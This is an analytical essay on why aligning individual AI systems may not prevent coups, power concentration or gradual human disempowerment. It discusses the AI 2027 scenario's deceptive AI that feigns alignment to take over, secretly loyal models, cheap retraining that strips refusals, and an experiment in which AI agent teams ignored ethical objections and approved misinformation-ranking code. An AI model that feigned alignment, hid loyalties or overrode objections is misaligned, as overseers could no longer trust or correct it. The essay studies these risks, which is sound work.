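A secretly loyal model is aligned with the plotter but not with anyone else, including the army that bought it, so some alignment research would help prevent this kind of coup. A method that reveals a model's real aims could reveal a hidden loyalty as well as a hidden goal of escaping, if someone other than the plotter can use it.

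A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. This could happen inside a company whose AI had begun to speed up its own research, before outsiders knew how capable the AI had become. Even without an official position, the group could use its advantage to gain influence until it was strong enough to take over.

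No coup of this kind has happened, and armies still consist mainly of people. A group with highly capable AI but no robots would have to persuade or deceive humans into fighting for it, and its opponents would probably have AI too. These are good reasons to think the danger is not immediate, but they weaken as governments automate their armed forces and as the gap between the best AI and the rest grows.

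Alignment does not help much if the person giving the orders is planning a coup. One participant in a forum discussion joked that alignment would seem to be working if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* mostly recommends measures that divide power. Companies should apply rules against misuse to their own leaders, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. Governments should buy the AI for critical services from more than one supplier, so nobody can corrupt all of it at once.

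### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes what might happen if alignment succeeded and nobody had divided the power beforehand. In the scenario, a leading American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research until its systems surpass humans at everything. In the "race" ending, one of two, misaligned AI pretends to be aligned until it has enough control over the economy and the military to take over.

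The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* recounts the "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. The company then builds safer models and aligns them. By then, a committee of the US president, some of the president's appointees and the head of the company controls the most powerful technology in history.

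The committee has to decide what the AI should aim for. It considers whether the AI should serve all humans, serve only Americans, or give equal weight to each committee member's views. It also considers whether it needs safeguards against its own members becoming too power-hungry. But the members mostly try to avoid these questions because they have more pressing matters to think about.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this as the more hopeful ending. They stress that they do not endorse many of the choices in it, and they consider its assumptions about alignment optimistic. Even under those assumptions, everyone else ends up dependent on a handful of people whom nobody elected to run the world.

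The committee's members would have some reason to restrain one another, since each would lose if another took sole control. But a majority could agree to share power and exclude the public. Their AI could do an army's work, so they would not need an army's consent, and if it could also run the economy, they would not need taxpayers. An election might remove the president, but only if the committee accepted the result.

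The same team later recommended an alternative in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast interview about the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the slower pace is meant to ease problems including loss of control and concentrated power. The team evidently does not expect solving alignment to spread power by itself.

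### Who would command a real company's AI?

OpenBrain is fictional, but a real company, Anthropic, recently had to explain who controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes an arrangement that leaves ordinary shareholders with almost no influence.

One special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything that Anthropic's shareholders decide, and all the public's shares together carry the other 49.9 per cent. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the special share. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If no majority of them agrees on how to use it, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.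 The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board of directors, and the founders' share carries the right to elect the rest. At the time of the filing, the trust had four members and one empty seat. The members were its chair, Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; a former head of the US central bank; the head of a national security think tank; and a Harvard physicist.

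Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic and can overrule its trust if the employees join them. Once enough founders leave, the trust will be in charge. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good body for overseeing a company, but not designed for AI safety.

This divides authority among more people than in a company controlled by a single founder. The trust could elect directors who would dismiss a chief executive for misusing the company's AI. But shareholders and directors act slowly, and they first have to know that something is wrong. Someone with direct access to a very powerful unreleased model might do a great deal with it between two board meetings. The filing describes who can replace the company's leaders, which is not quite the same as who can give its AI orders. A government might also take command of the AI in an emergency,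 whatever the shareholders had agreed.

### Several people with obedient AI

The dangers are different if nobody gains a decisive lead. The forum essay that prompted the reply about superhuman advisers argues that self-improving AI systems that obey their own operators would probably lead to disaster in this situation too.

First, the essay predicts that the earliest human-level AI will follow orders. Obedience is probably easier to achieve than good values, and it lets people correct mistakes as they go. The people in charge also tend to like power and to prefer their own values to an average of everyone's, so even a weak technical case for obedience would give them an excuse to build the obedient AI they already want.

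Second, it predicts that nobody will use the first such AI to stop everyone else from building one. If progress is gradual, the AI won't have miraculous weapons. Its operators would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them, then watch the whole world to prevent new ones. The attempt might fail or set off a nuclear war, and most company leaders would not dare to try it. A government might dare, but other governments would be more likely to see its attempt as an act of war.

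More and more people would then acquire AI that can improve itself. Eventually somebody would tell theirs to hide, build its own factories, become more intelligent and take over. It might work underground or away from Earth. Even somebody who was not especially cruel might decide that it was safer to act first if they expected a rival to do this.

The danger depends heavily on the number of holders. If each of nine holders independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of ordering such an attack, the chance of at least one attack within ten years would be about 60 per cent. With a hundred holders, the chance would be about 63 per cent within a single year.

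The essay compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. The comparison fits rulers who would rather dominate the world than share it. Other rulers might prefer peace and attack only out of fear.

Suppose that a ruler values lasting peace at 1, victory in a damaged world at 0.6 and defeat at 0. If a first strike always succeeds, the ruler gains by attacking once the chance that a rival will attack exceeds 40 per cent. If a first strike succeeds only half the time, and failure means defeat, attacking is worth 0.3, so the ruler gains by attacking only if that chance exceeds 70 per cent. Peace is therefore more likely when surprise attacks are less reliable or rulers are less afraid of one another, and both conditions depend on more than whether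 the AI is obedient.

Critics argued that two of the essay's steps seem to conflict. If the first person to attack would win, the first group to have the AI could have won too and prevented anyone else from getting it. If that group was too weak to do so, a later attacker would presumably also struggle to defeat everybody. Another critic added that stopping rivals for a few years may be much easier than controlling the world forever.

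This objection is strong against the claim that attacking would be easy even though preventing rivals had been impossible, but weaker against the essay's broader warning. One defender of the essay pointed out that an early group might be able to stop its rivals but hesitate because many people would die, and that a more ruthless group might later go ahead. The defender feared that the delay would make the eventual conflict bloodier. Even if the first group acted early and succeeded, its unchallenged power would then be a problem for the world.

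Another critic doubted that attackers have such a large advantage in most fields. The critic thought biotechnology came closest, because a virus might spread before anyone could develop a defence. In other fields, defenders would have their own capable AI, and a secret factory would need materials and energy that somebody might notice. The cyberattacks of 2026 partly support this objection, since defenders could have stopped nearly all of them, but an attacker needs only one field in which defence fails.

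Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful comparison. Nine states have them, and the fear of retaliation has so far prevented a nuclear war. The essayist acknowledged this but thought nine was a small number. A commenter replied that more nuclear powers could strengthen deterrence, because any attacker would have to fear all the others.

Deterrence works best when a victim can identify the attacker and still hit back. A missile launch usually reveals the attacker, but an AI might release a virus that looks natural, or hide until it is strong enough to win. Fear of retaliation also has little effect on someone like Nielsen's cultist, who wants the world to end. Adding more states might strengthen deterrence, but thousands of private groups probably would not.

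After discussing these objections, the essay's author still thought that none of the proposals would work reliably. The author did come to think that humanity could survive for a while if a few governments controlled a handful of such AI systems, but not indefinitely, unless the AI found new ways for the governments to cooperate.

The author now hopes that the danger will become obvious to the first people who discuss world politics with a superhuman AI. Those people would then declare a worldwide halt to development, enforce it with as little violence as possible, and promise to share the benefits so that other governments would agree. They would use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values, and hand over control to it before somebody worse took charge. Like the other plans for moving from obedient AI to good AI, this one depends on the operators giving up their power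 at the end.

### Training AI to refuse

The main reply to all these fears is that developers can train AI to refuse to help with mass murder or a coup. Many commercial models already refuse dangerous requests, and Nielsen grants that this training has had some success.

An AI model's refusal to help with misuse protects the public only if criminals cannot get a similar model that complies. Nielsen thinks they will get one. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open model to give much more help with making pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars. Armies and some open-source developers may not want the safeguards, because they disagree with companies about which knowledge is too dangerous to share.

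Nielsen concludes that refusal is unstable, since it is simpler to build an AI that seeks the truth than to agree on which truths it should withhold. This seems right about models that anyone can download, but less convincing about the most capable models if their developers keep them secure. Those models could refuse to design a virus while helping governments prepare for one, and even a delay of a year or two before criminals caught up might save many lives.

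Refusal looks more useful against coups. Would-be rulers may need the most powerful AI, which few organisations have, and an AI army could refuse an order to attack a parliament, as the KGB unit did in 1991. But the people most able to misuse a company's AI may also control its training. One participant in the debate over the forum essay noted that it is easy to turn an open model with good values into one that merely obeys. A company's leaders could do the same to their own model in private.

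Training an AI to refuse dangerous requests also makes it less useful to honest people. A vaccine researcher may need to know how a virus evades the immune system, and a security tester has to break into computers. Criminals can pretend to be either, or divide a terrible project into tasks that look harmless. An AI trained to refuse enough requests to stop them will also refuse some honest users.

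In a political crisis, a wrong refusal could be disastrous. Suppose two people each claim to be the lawful president, and one orders the army's drones to surround the parliament. The order might be part of a coup or an attempt to stop one, so an AI that refuses could leave an elected government defenceless, and one that obeys could help overthrow it. Soldiers facing the same problem do not all reach the same conclusion, but thousands of copies of one model probably would.

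Developers want an AI to accept retraining so that they can correct it if its values turn out to be wrong. But if it always accepts retraining, plotters can easily get around its refusals by removing its objections before they give the order. If it resists retraining to prevent this, its developers may be unable to correct it when its values really are wrong.

A possible compromise is for the AI to decline harmful orders but not resist being shut down or retrained. The company would then require several people who do not answer to one another to approve any change to what the AI refuses. Plotters would again need the cooperation of other people, now those who guard the training process.

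Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether the refusals were genuine. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain writes rules for its models and assures the government that the models will refuse malicious requests. The company can observe the models' behavior but cannot check whether they have really adopted the rules. A model might refuse to help with a coup in every test and still help with a real one.

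## The view that people could lose influence even if every AI obeys

People could lose control of their future without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a world in which companies, governments and individuals keep replacing humans with AI that does the job better. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, but together they leave humans unable to steer the economy, the state or their culture, even though the AI may do what its operators want throughout. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. They think the loss would be permanent and could end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

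The argument starts from why institutions serve people today. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but companies have also needed workers and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

### Work, government and culture

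Economists' standard argument is that people would still have jobs even if AI were better than them at everything, because AI could concentrate on the tasks where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh the value of their work. He points out that companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. Wages could also fall below the cost of food, because if AI can do a clerk's daily work for 50 cents, no employer has a reason to pay the clerk much more than that.

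Once factories and offices are designed around machines, requiring a human to approve each step slows work down and introduces mistakes. A hospital's managers might prefer human surgeons, but they would look reckless if they insisted on them when machines were safer. Investors would also have less reason to pay for universities and training.

Duvenaud thinks governments would change for similar reasons. In his view, Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries mainly because freedom, private property and education made countries rich and powerful. He thinks citizens have much less direct control over their governments than it seems, and that North Koreans have almost none. This history plays down the people who fought for the vote, though many of them won it by striking, or after wars in which the state had needed them as soldiers, which partly supports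 his point.

If AI supplied both economic growth and the army, a government could neglect its citizens and remain just as strong. It might even have a reason to weaken them. Duvenaud expects people living on state payments to have the time and motive to campaign constantly for larger payments, and governments to look for ways to escape that pressure.

A less familiar argument concerns culture, meaning the ideas, customs and stories that people pass on to one another. In the past, a group whose customs were harmful enough tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. If machines do the work, a group can hold ideas that would once have ruined it, including the idea that humans should step aside. AI will also produce much of what people read and watch, and may develop ideas in conversation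 with other AI.

Online video already shows how people can end up with a culture few of them would choose. Viewers regret the hours they spend on clickbait, and its makers know it is low quality, but those who make something better lose their audience. Giving every video-maker an obedient AI would not help, since each would presumably ask it to get them more views.

People who lose influence in one of these areas can normally use another to win it back. Workers who lose their wages can vote for a government that protects them, and voters can strike if the government ignores them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all these protections would weaken together. As companies automated, they would gain money for lobbying and the state would come to depend on their taxes, so it would have less reason to slow automation down. People would also hear from their AI companions and their leaders that human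 decisions are slow and unreliable, which would make it easier to accept the next replacement of people by AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, some people notice what is happening to them and fight back. They react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank. Jedlička therefore expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

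This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power steadily. It is less clear that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička argues only that history could branch, reverse or jump. Strikes work only while employers still need the strikers, so people would have to resist early, when the danger is hardest to see.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

Suppose a state raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on what workers earn and spend. A school programme that costs $5 billion raises pupils' later earnings enough to bring in $8 billion in tax, so even a finance minister who didn't care about children would fund it. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the state could lose $40 billion, so ministers have a reason to negotiate.

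Now suppose AI does nearly all the work, and four AI companies each provide a quarter of the $80 billion. The school programme still costs $5 billion but no longer brings in any money. Hardly anyone has a job, so hardly anyone can strike. But any one of the companies can cost the state $20 billion by moving its data centres abroad. If it asks for the electricity a city uses, or for protection from lawsuits, the minister has a strong reason to agree.

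The citizens can still vote, and a party that closed the schools would probably lose the next election. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes letting AI agents act through companies with human owners, answers the fear of gradual disempowerment partly by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These powers protect people as long as governments respect election results. Governments do so partly because workers can bring the country to a halt and soldiers may refuse to fire on them. People who had lost that leverage would depend on the law and their leaders' good will.

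Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens less well than countries with more varied economies do. Political scientists call a government that lives on such income a rentier state. It has less incentive to develop its people's skills or listen to their opinions. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on every powerful government and company.

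*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Saudis pay no income tax on their wages and receive free health care, but they cannot vote out their king. Their example suggests that people can live comfortably and still have little say when the state does not need them for revenue. This is closer than poverty to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by disempowerment.

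Norway is the best-known exception. When it found its large oil fields in 1969, it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service, and it saves much of the income in a public fund for later generations. Norwegians have stayed prosperous and kept their vote. So resource income does not doom a country, and having strong institutions before the money arrives seems to matter a great deal.

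But Norway does not show that democracy can survive when people's work has lost its value. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes, and the country would stop functioning without them. Even the harshest oil state needs human police officers and engineers. AI might replace them too, and the danger would then be greater than the experience of oil states suggests.

A state can also come to depend on an industry long before that industry dominates the economy. By 1900 nitrate and iodine supplied half of the Chilean government's revenue, although they made up only 14 per cent of the country's output.

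*Token Taxes* recommends passing a tax on AI use before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. The tax would pay for support that people might badly need. But it would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue, and this kind of dependence causes the resource curse, according to the paper. Giving citizens their own shares in the AI economy would avoid some of this problem, because their income would not depend on annual budget decisions.

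Even a government that wanted to be generous might worry about falling behind its rivals. Suppose two states each own AI systems and factories that earn a return of 20 per cent a year. One spends half of that return on its citizens, the other spends a tenth, and both reinvest the rest. After twenty years the second state is about four times as rich as the first. But if a decent life for everyone took only a hundredth of the return, a state that paid for it would be just 3 per cent poorer after twenty years than one that spent nothing on its citizens. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends largely on whether the cost of supporting people stays roughly fixed while the economy grows, or whether people expect a constant share of the growth. Food and shelter would probably become a small expense, but land and energy might remain expensive if machines could use them too.

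### Critch's account of competing firms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch reached a similar conclusion by looking at industries. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he distinguishes a "machine economy" from a "human economy". The machine economy consists of the industries needed to build and run machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as farming, health care, education and entertainment.

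With enough automation, the machine economy could become self-sufficient. An automated mine could supply a factory that made chips for a data centre, which would run the mine. Companies in this loop could grow by trading with one another, without needing human customers. Even if every AI involved obeyed its owners, these companies could then crowd out the human economy, and people might die from pollution, resource shortages or armed conflict.

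Critch thinks some owners would let this happen because they are shortsighted, care only about their own goals, dislike humanity or regard AI as its rightful successor. Critch calls accepting humanity's replacement by AI "successionism", and expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they too die. Critch also estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. This estimate is a personal impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey result.

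Critch estimates a chance of about 35 per cent that humanity loses control of one of the first human-level AI systems and dies out as a result. A more gradual route to extinction adds another 50 per cent, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival. If humanity avoided the early loss of control, its chance of extinction would therefore still be about 77 per cent (50 divided by 65). On this estimate, making AI obedient would remove the smaller part of the danger. The figures are a personal forecast, which Critch hopes people will act to change.

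Two objections from readers of Critch's essay suggest that 50 per cent is too high. One reader thought technology that could run a whole economy without people would also produce terrible weapons, so if humanity died out, the deliberate or accidental use of those weapons would probably be the cause. Another pointed out that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's money and political power. They would only have to recognise together that it was coming and agree on how to stop it, and AI could help them do both.

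Critch proposes building up industries that serve people, particularly health care, so that companies with a stake in human survival lobby for it. A reader asked how those industries could keep their influence if humans had no economic, political or military power to back them. Critch replied that they could not, and that humans must keep some of that power to avoid extinction.

### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

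If alignment were solved, people could ask a trustworthy and very capable AI where these trends were leading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest version of this objection. Its author agrees that humans would stop earning wages, but expects them to keep owning the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, whose AI can invest it as well as anyone else's AI could. People with money would also shape culture through what they buy. Those who let AI-made entertainment take over their lives would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

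The author finds it especially hard to see how the people at the top could lose power. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they would have what the author calls "truthful superintelligent assistants" to warn them of disaster. Each would have selfish reasons to listen, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. The author concludes that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small number of humans holding all the power. Every human could still lose influence despite aligned AI, but the author guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

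The difference between these outcomes may not matter much to most people, because somebody with no job, savings or political leverage has lost control whether a machine or a billionaire makes the decisions. The objection therefore does little to show that alignment is enough, although it suggests that who owns and commands AI deserves more attention than the risk that nobody is in charge.

Income from investments may also be less secure than the essay assumes. Kulveit replied in the comments that this income depends on the state to enforce property rights and to collect and share out taxes. The author answered that people already depend on the state for this. That is true, but a defender of the paper pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still work. The defender also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in the leading AI companies, even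 with good advice. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which eases the problem only for people with money to invest.

Duvenaud calls aligned advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that they would be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. His example is the First World War, where he thinks efforts to avoid the conflict may have contributed to it. He also doubts that governments would let everyone have a completely loyal AI. They would have good reason to forbid AI to help with bombs, and might then forbid it to help organise an effective protest. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a restricted version.

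The first of these replies is a concession that the story needs a failure to coordinate. The second means that many people would not have an AI aligned with them, even if engineers knew how to build one. Neither reply requires an AI to disobey its operator.

Kulveit thinks the critics also misunderstand who controls large institutions. A president or chief executive often serves the organisation more than they direct it, and he expects institutions to have AI that serves the institutions' own interests. If a government's AI serves the state as a whole, officials may end up signing whatever it recommends, as the British king signs laws he does not write. If the AI instead serves the president personally, the country is close to a dictatorship. Kulveit accepts that an AI carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity would avoid the problem, but this is far more than people usually mean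 by alignment.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why leaders would not notice this loss of influence and change the AI's goals. Another critic points out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, and it suggests that people with formal power seldom give it up without resisting.

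Competition might still force people to give up control. One defender of the disempowerment argument imagined two rival groups with equally good AI. The first tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the second adds that its human members must stay in charge. This requirement puts the second group at a disadvantage, so if the stronger group eliminates the weaker, the first wins, but its members are no longer in control. A critic replied that the second group's members could stay in charge without approving every decision. Their AI could compete just as hard and leave them to decide only how to use what it gains.

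The critic's answer is convincing if the AI is aligned and its owners can be sure of that. If they can't be sure, they have to keep checking its work, which takes time that a less careful rival saves. Even a complete solution to alignment might therefore leave some of the competitive pressure, unless it also gave people a quick way to verify that an AI was aligned.

The critical essay also attempts a version of the story that works even if alignment is solved. In it, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Governments want AI that justifies what they are already doing. A minority still value the truth, but everyone else takes their warnings as insults. The essay's author found this more persuasive than expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, which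 may make it truthful elsewhere, and because a company's own staff would want honest answers.

The same essay questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern in their interests better than they could. This is plausible for an AI with good values, but less comforting if the AI merely obeys, since the people it governs may not be those who give it orders.

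### Evidence so far

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, wages should keep shrinking as a share of national income even after workers have had time to retrain. A wave of layoffs followed by new kinds of jobs would be evidence against their view. Most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs, so the main process they describe has not got very far. This is expected, since their argument concerns AI that can replace people almost everywhere.

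Public finances have not yet changed as the argument predicts either. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income tax and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of the US federal government's revenue, and taxes on company profits supplied about a tenth. But individual income tax includes tax on investment gains, so a boom in AI shares could raise it without anyone earning higher wages. A clearer warning sign would be a government that drew a growing share of its revenue from AI companies and then cut spending on education, as rentier states can. If a country that already depended on AI revenue funded its schools generously and held free elections, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

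Some leaders have begun to hand decisions to AI, at least in name. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public contracts. Rama remained responsible for it, so this is only weak evidence that humans are losing control. It would be more worrying if officials could no longer explain or reverse such systems' decisions.

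The most direct research on delegation concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. Some users asked Claude to write personal messages and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and became more frequent over time.

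*Who's in Charge?* does not count asking AI for advice, or even deferring to it, as disempowering in itself. It connects its findings to the larger argument by considering teams of humans and AI, which will probably compete with unaided people before AI competes alone. If these teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people care about while humans still hold the jobs. The conversations do not show that this is happening in workplaces. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a company that trains its AI to please customers could unintentionally make the problem worse.

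## The view that safe AI systems can be unsafe together

Some medicines are safe to take alone and dangerous to take together. Aspirin and the blood thinner warfarin both prevent clots, but a patient who takes both has a much higher risk of serious bleeding. The fallacy of composition is the assumption that whatever is true of each part must be true of the whole. The assumption sometimes holds, as with a wall built entirely of red bricks, which is red. Developers mostly train and test one model at a time, but companies increasingly run models in teams and release them into a world with many other AI systems, so it matters whether the assumption holds for alignment.

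In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose". Individually aligned systems may not be aligned as a group, and a well-behaved group may still harm the society around it.

Großmann first argues that alignment has no clear target. People disagree about values and change their minds, and AI may influence those changes, so a society used to AI agents might come to approve of things it would once have rejected. Großmann then argues that nobody can guarantee alignment even with a fixed target. No general procedure can check how a sufficiently complex system will behave in every situation, and training covers only a finite number of examples. Rare failures also add up. An AI that fails once in a million requests and handles a billion a day will fail a thousand times a day.

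The mathematical results behind the second claim concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges. No general procedure can check all ordinary software either, but aircraft still fly safely on it. The second claim is therefore a stronger objection to certainty about alignment than to alignment that is good enough to rely on. The third claim matters most here because it assumes that somebody has aligned an AI with an agreed target.

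### How aligned systems could still cause harm

An AI's actions can change the world it learns from. Großmann gives the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. Two districts have equal crime, but the police happen to have recorded 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one crime there. After 100 days the records show 111 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second, so the software appears to have been right from the start.

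It is debatable whether this software was aligned. It did what its makers asked, but the police presumably wanted to know about actual crime, not their own records. A more capable AI that understood this could send some patrols out at random to check its predictions. Better alignment would help with loops like this, though an AI would still have to foresee the loop to avoid it.

Harmless help can also enable someone to do harm they couldn't manage alone. Großmann describes hackers who can break into familiar systems but would give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. An aligned AI might explain the software, interpret its logs and adapt existing code, as it does for honest programmers. If the attack has five steps, and the hackers have a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first four but a 5 per cent chance of completing the fifth, they succeed about 3 per cent of the time.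 If the AI raises their chance on the fifth step to 80 per cent, they succeed about 52 per cent of the time. This is misuse, but training the AI to refuse harmful requests may not prevent it, because each request looks harmless.

Institutions can be damaged even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a planning office can read 200 objections a month, which is enough when residents write them themselves. If AI can draft an objection in seconds, the office might receive 20,000. Every objection could be sincere, and every AI could be doing what its user wanted. *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* argues that such dangers come from widespread use of AI, not from individual outputs, and that they threaten a society's ability to work out what it wants and achieve it through its institutions.

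One response is to align groups of AI systems as well as individual ones. Großmann supports this but thinks the same problem would recur in larger systems. A team of AI agents might serve a hospital well and still cause trouble when it deals with insurers, regulators and their AI. Somebody would then have to establish alignment for that larger system, and again for the society that contains it.

Taken far enough, this view again defines "aligned" to mean just that everything turns out well. It is more useful in a narrower form, which is that a company that has tested one agent does not yet know how a thousand of them will behave together.

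### An experiment with AI organisations

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, compared a single AI agent with teams of agents running the same model. They used 12 tasks in which a business could get better results by acting less ethically.

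Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy. Its agents had jobs such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they emailed one another before one of them wrote a proposal for the client. The single agent received the same list of jobs and had to imagine a discussion among the people doing them. Each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or individual. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent and noted that poorer and minority customers brought in the most money through late fees and repeated refinancing. This resembled the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had paid $335 million to settle accusations of discriminatory lending.

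Seven AI models from different companies graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on both business success and ethics, and the researchers averaged their scores. The six criteria for business success included how practical a proposal was and how much money it would make the client. The eight criteria for ethics included avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy, and were adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude.

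The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents that approved one another's code. One task was to build a system that recommended 50 news articles. The researchers measured business success by views and ethics by the share of misinformation, and false articles tended to attract more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score depended on how many cases the system missed.

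With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations achieved better business results than single agents but scored lower on ethics. In the consultancy, the single agent's average ethics score was 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals usually received nearly perfect ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about a fifth of the original difference.

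Proposals for the bank task could differ widely. One agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. Its proposal scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation proposed seeking customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and selling them loans designed for refinancing after 18 months. It also recommended keeping paperwork that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. That proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

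AI graders might have been rewarding cautious language, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if the client followed the proposal, however politely it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The AI graders' averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was recruited as an expert in ethics, so the check is useful but fairly rough.

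### Why the organisations did worse

Shen and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that dividing a task leaves each agent with a narrow view of it, while a single agent has to consider the whole plan. An agent that prepares financial projections for the bank can do its job without asking who will pay the fees. In the consultancy, agents with broad responsibilities raised concerns, while those with narrow ones mostly did not.

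In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the system should minimise misinformation, while another agent wrote code that ranked false articles higher. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the finished system's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent in the corresponding run. Both figures were well above the 5 per cent limit in the instructions, so the single agent was not well aligned either.

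The other proposed cause is that agents who notice a problem fail to stop it. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical objections by email, but their colleagues ignored them, left them out of later messages and went ahead with the proposal. In a software team, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that would maximise misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway.

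Adding simple forms of review did not close the gap. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each can leave the ethics to somebody else. Rearranging the consultancy did not help much either. The researchers tested 90 versions with 3 to 16 agents, some in strict hierarchies and others with no managers, and found only small differences.

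A better model helped much more. The table shows how much lower organisations scored on ethics than single agents did, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Claude Opus 4.1 | Gap with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and organisations both behaved better than before, but the organisations remained just as far behind. Both models date from 2025, so the results don't show how large the gap is in newer ones.

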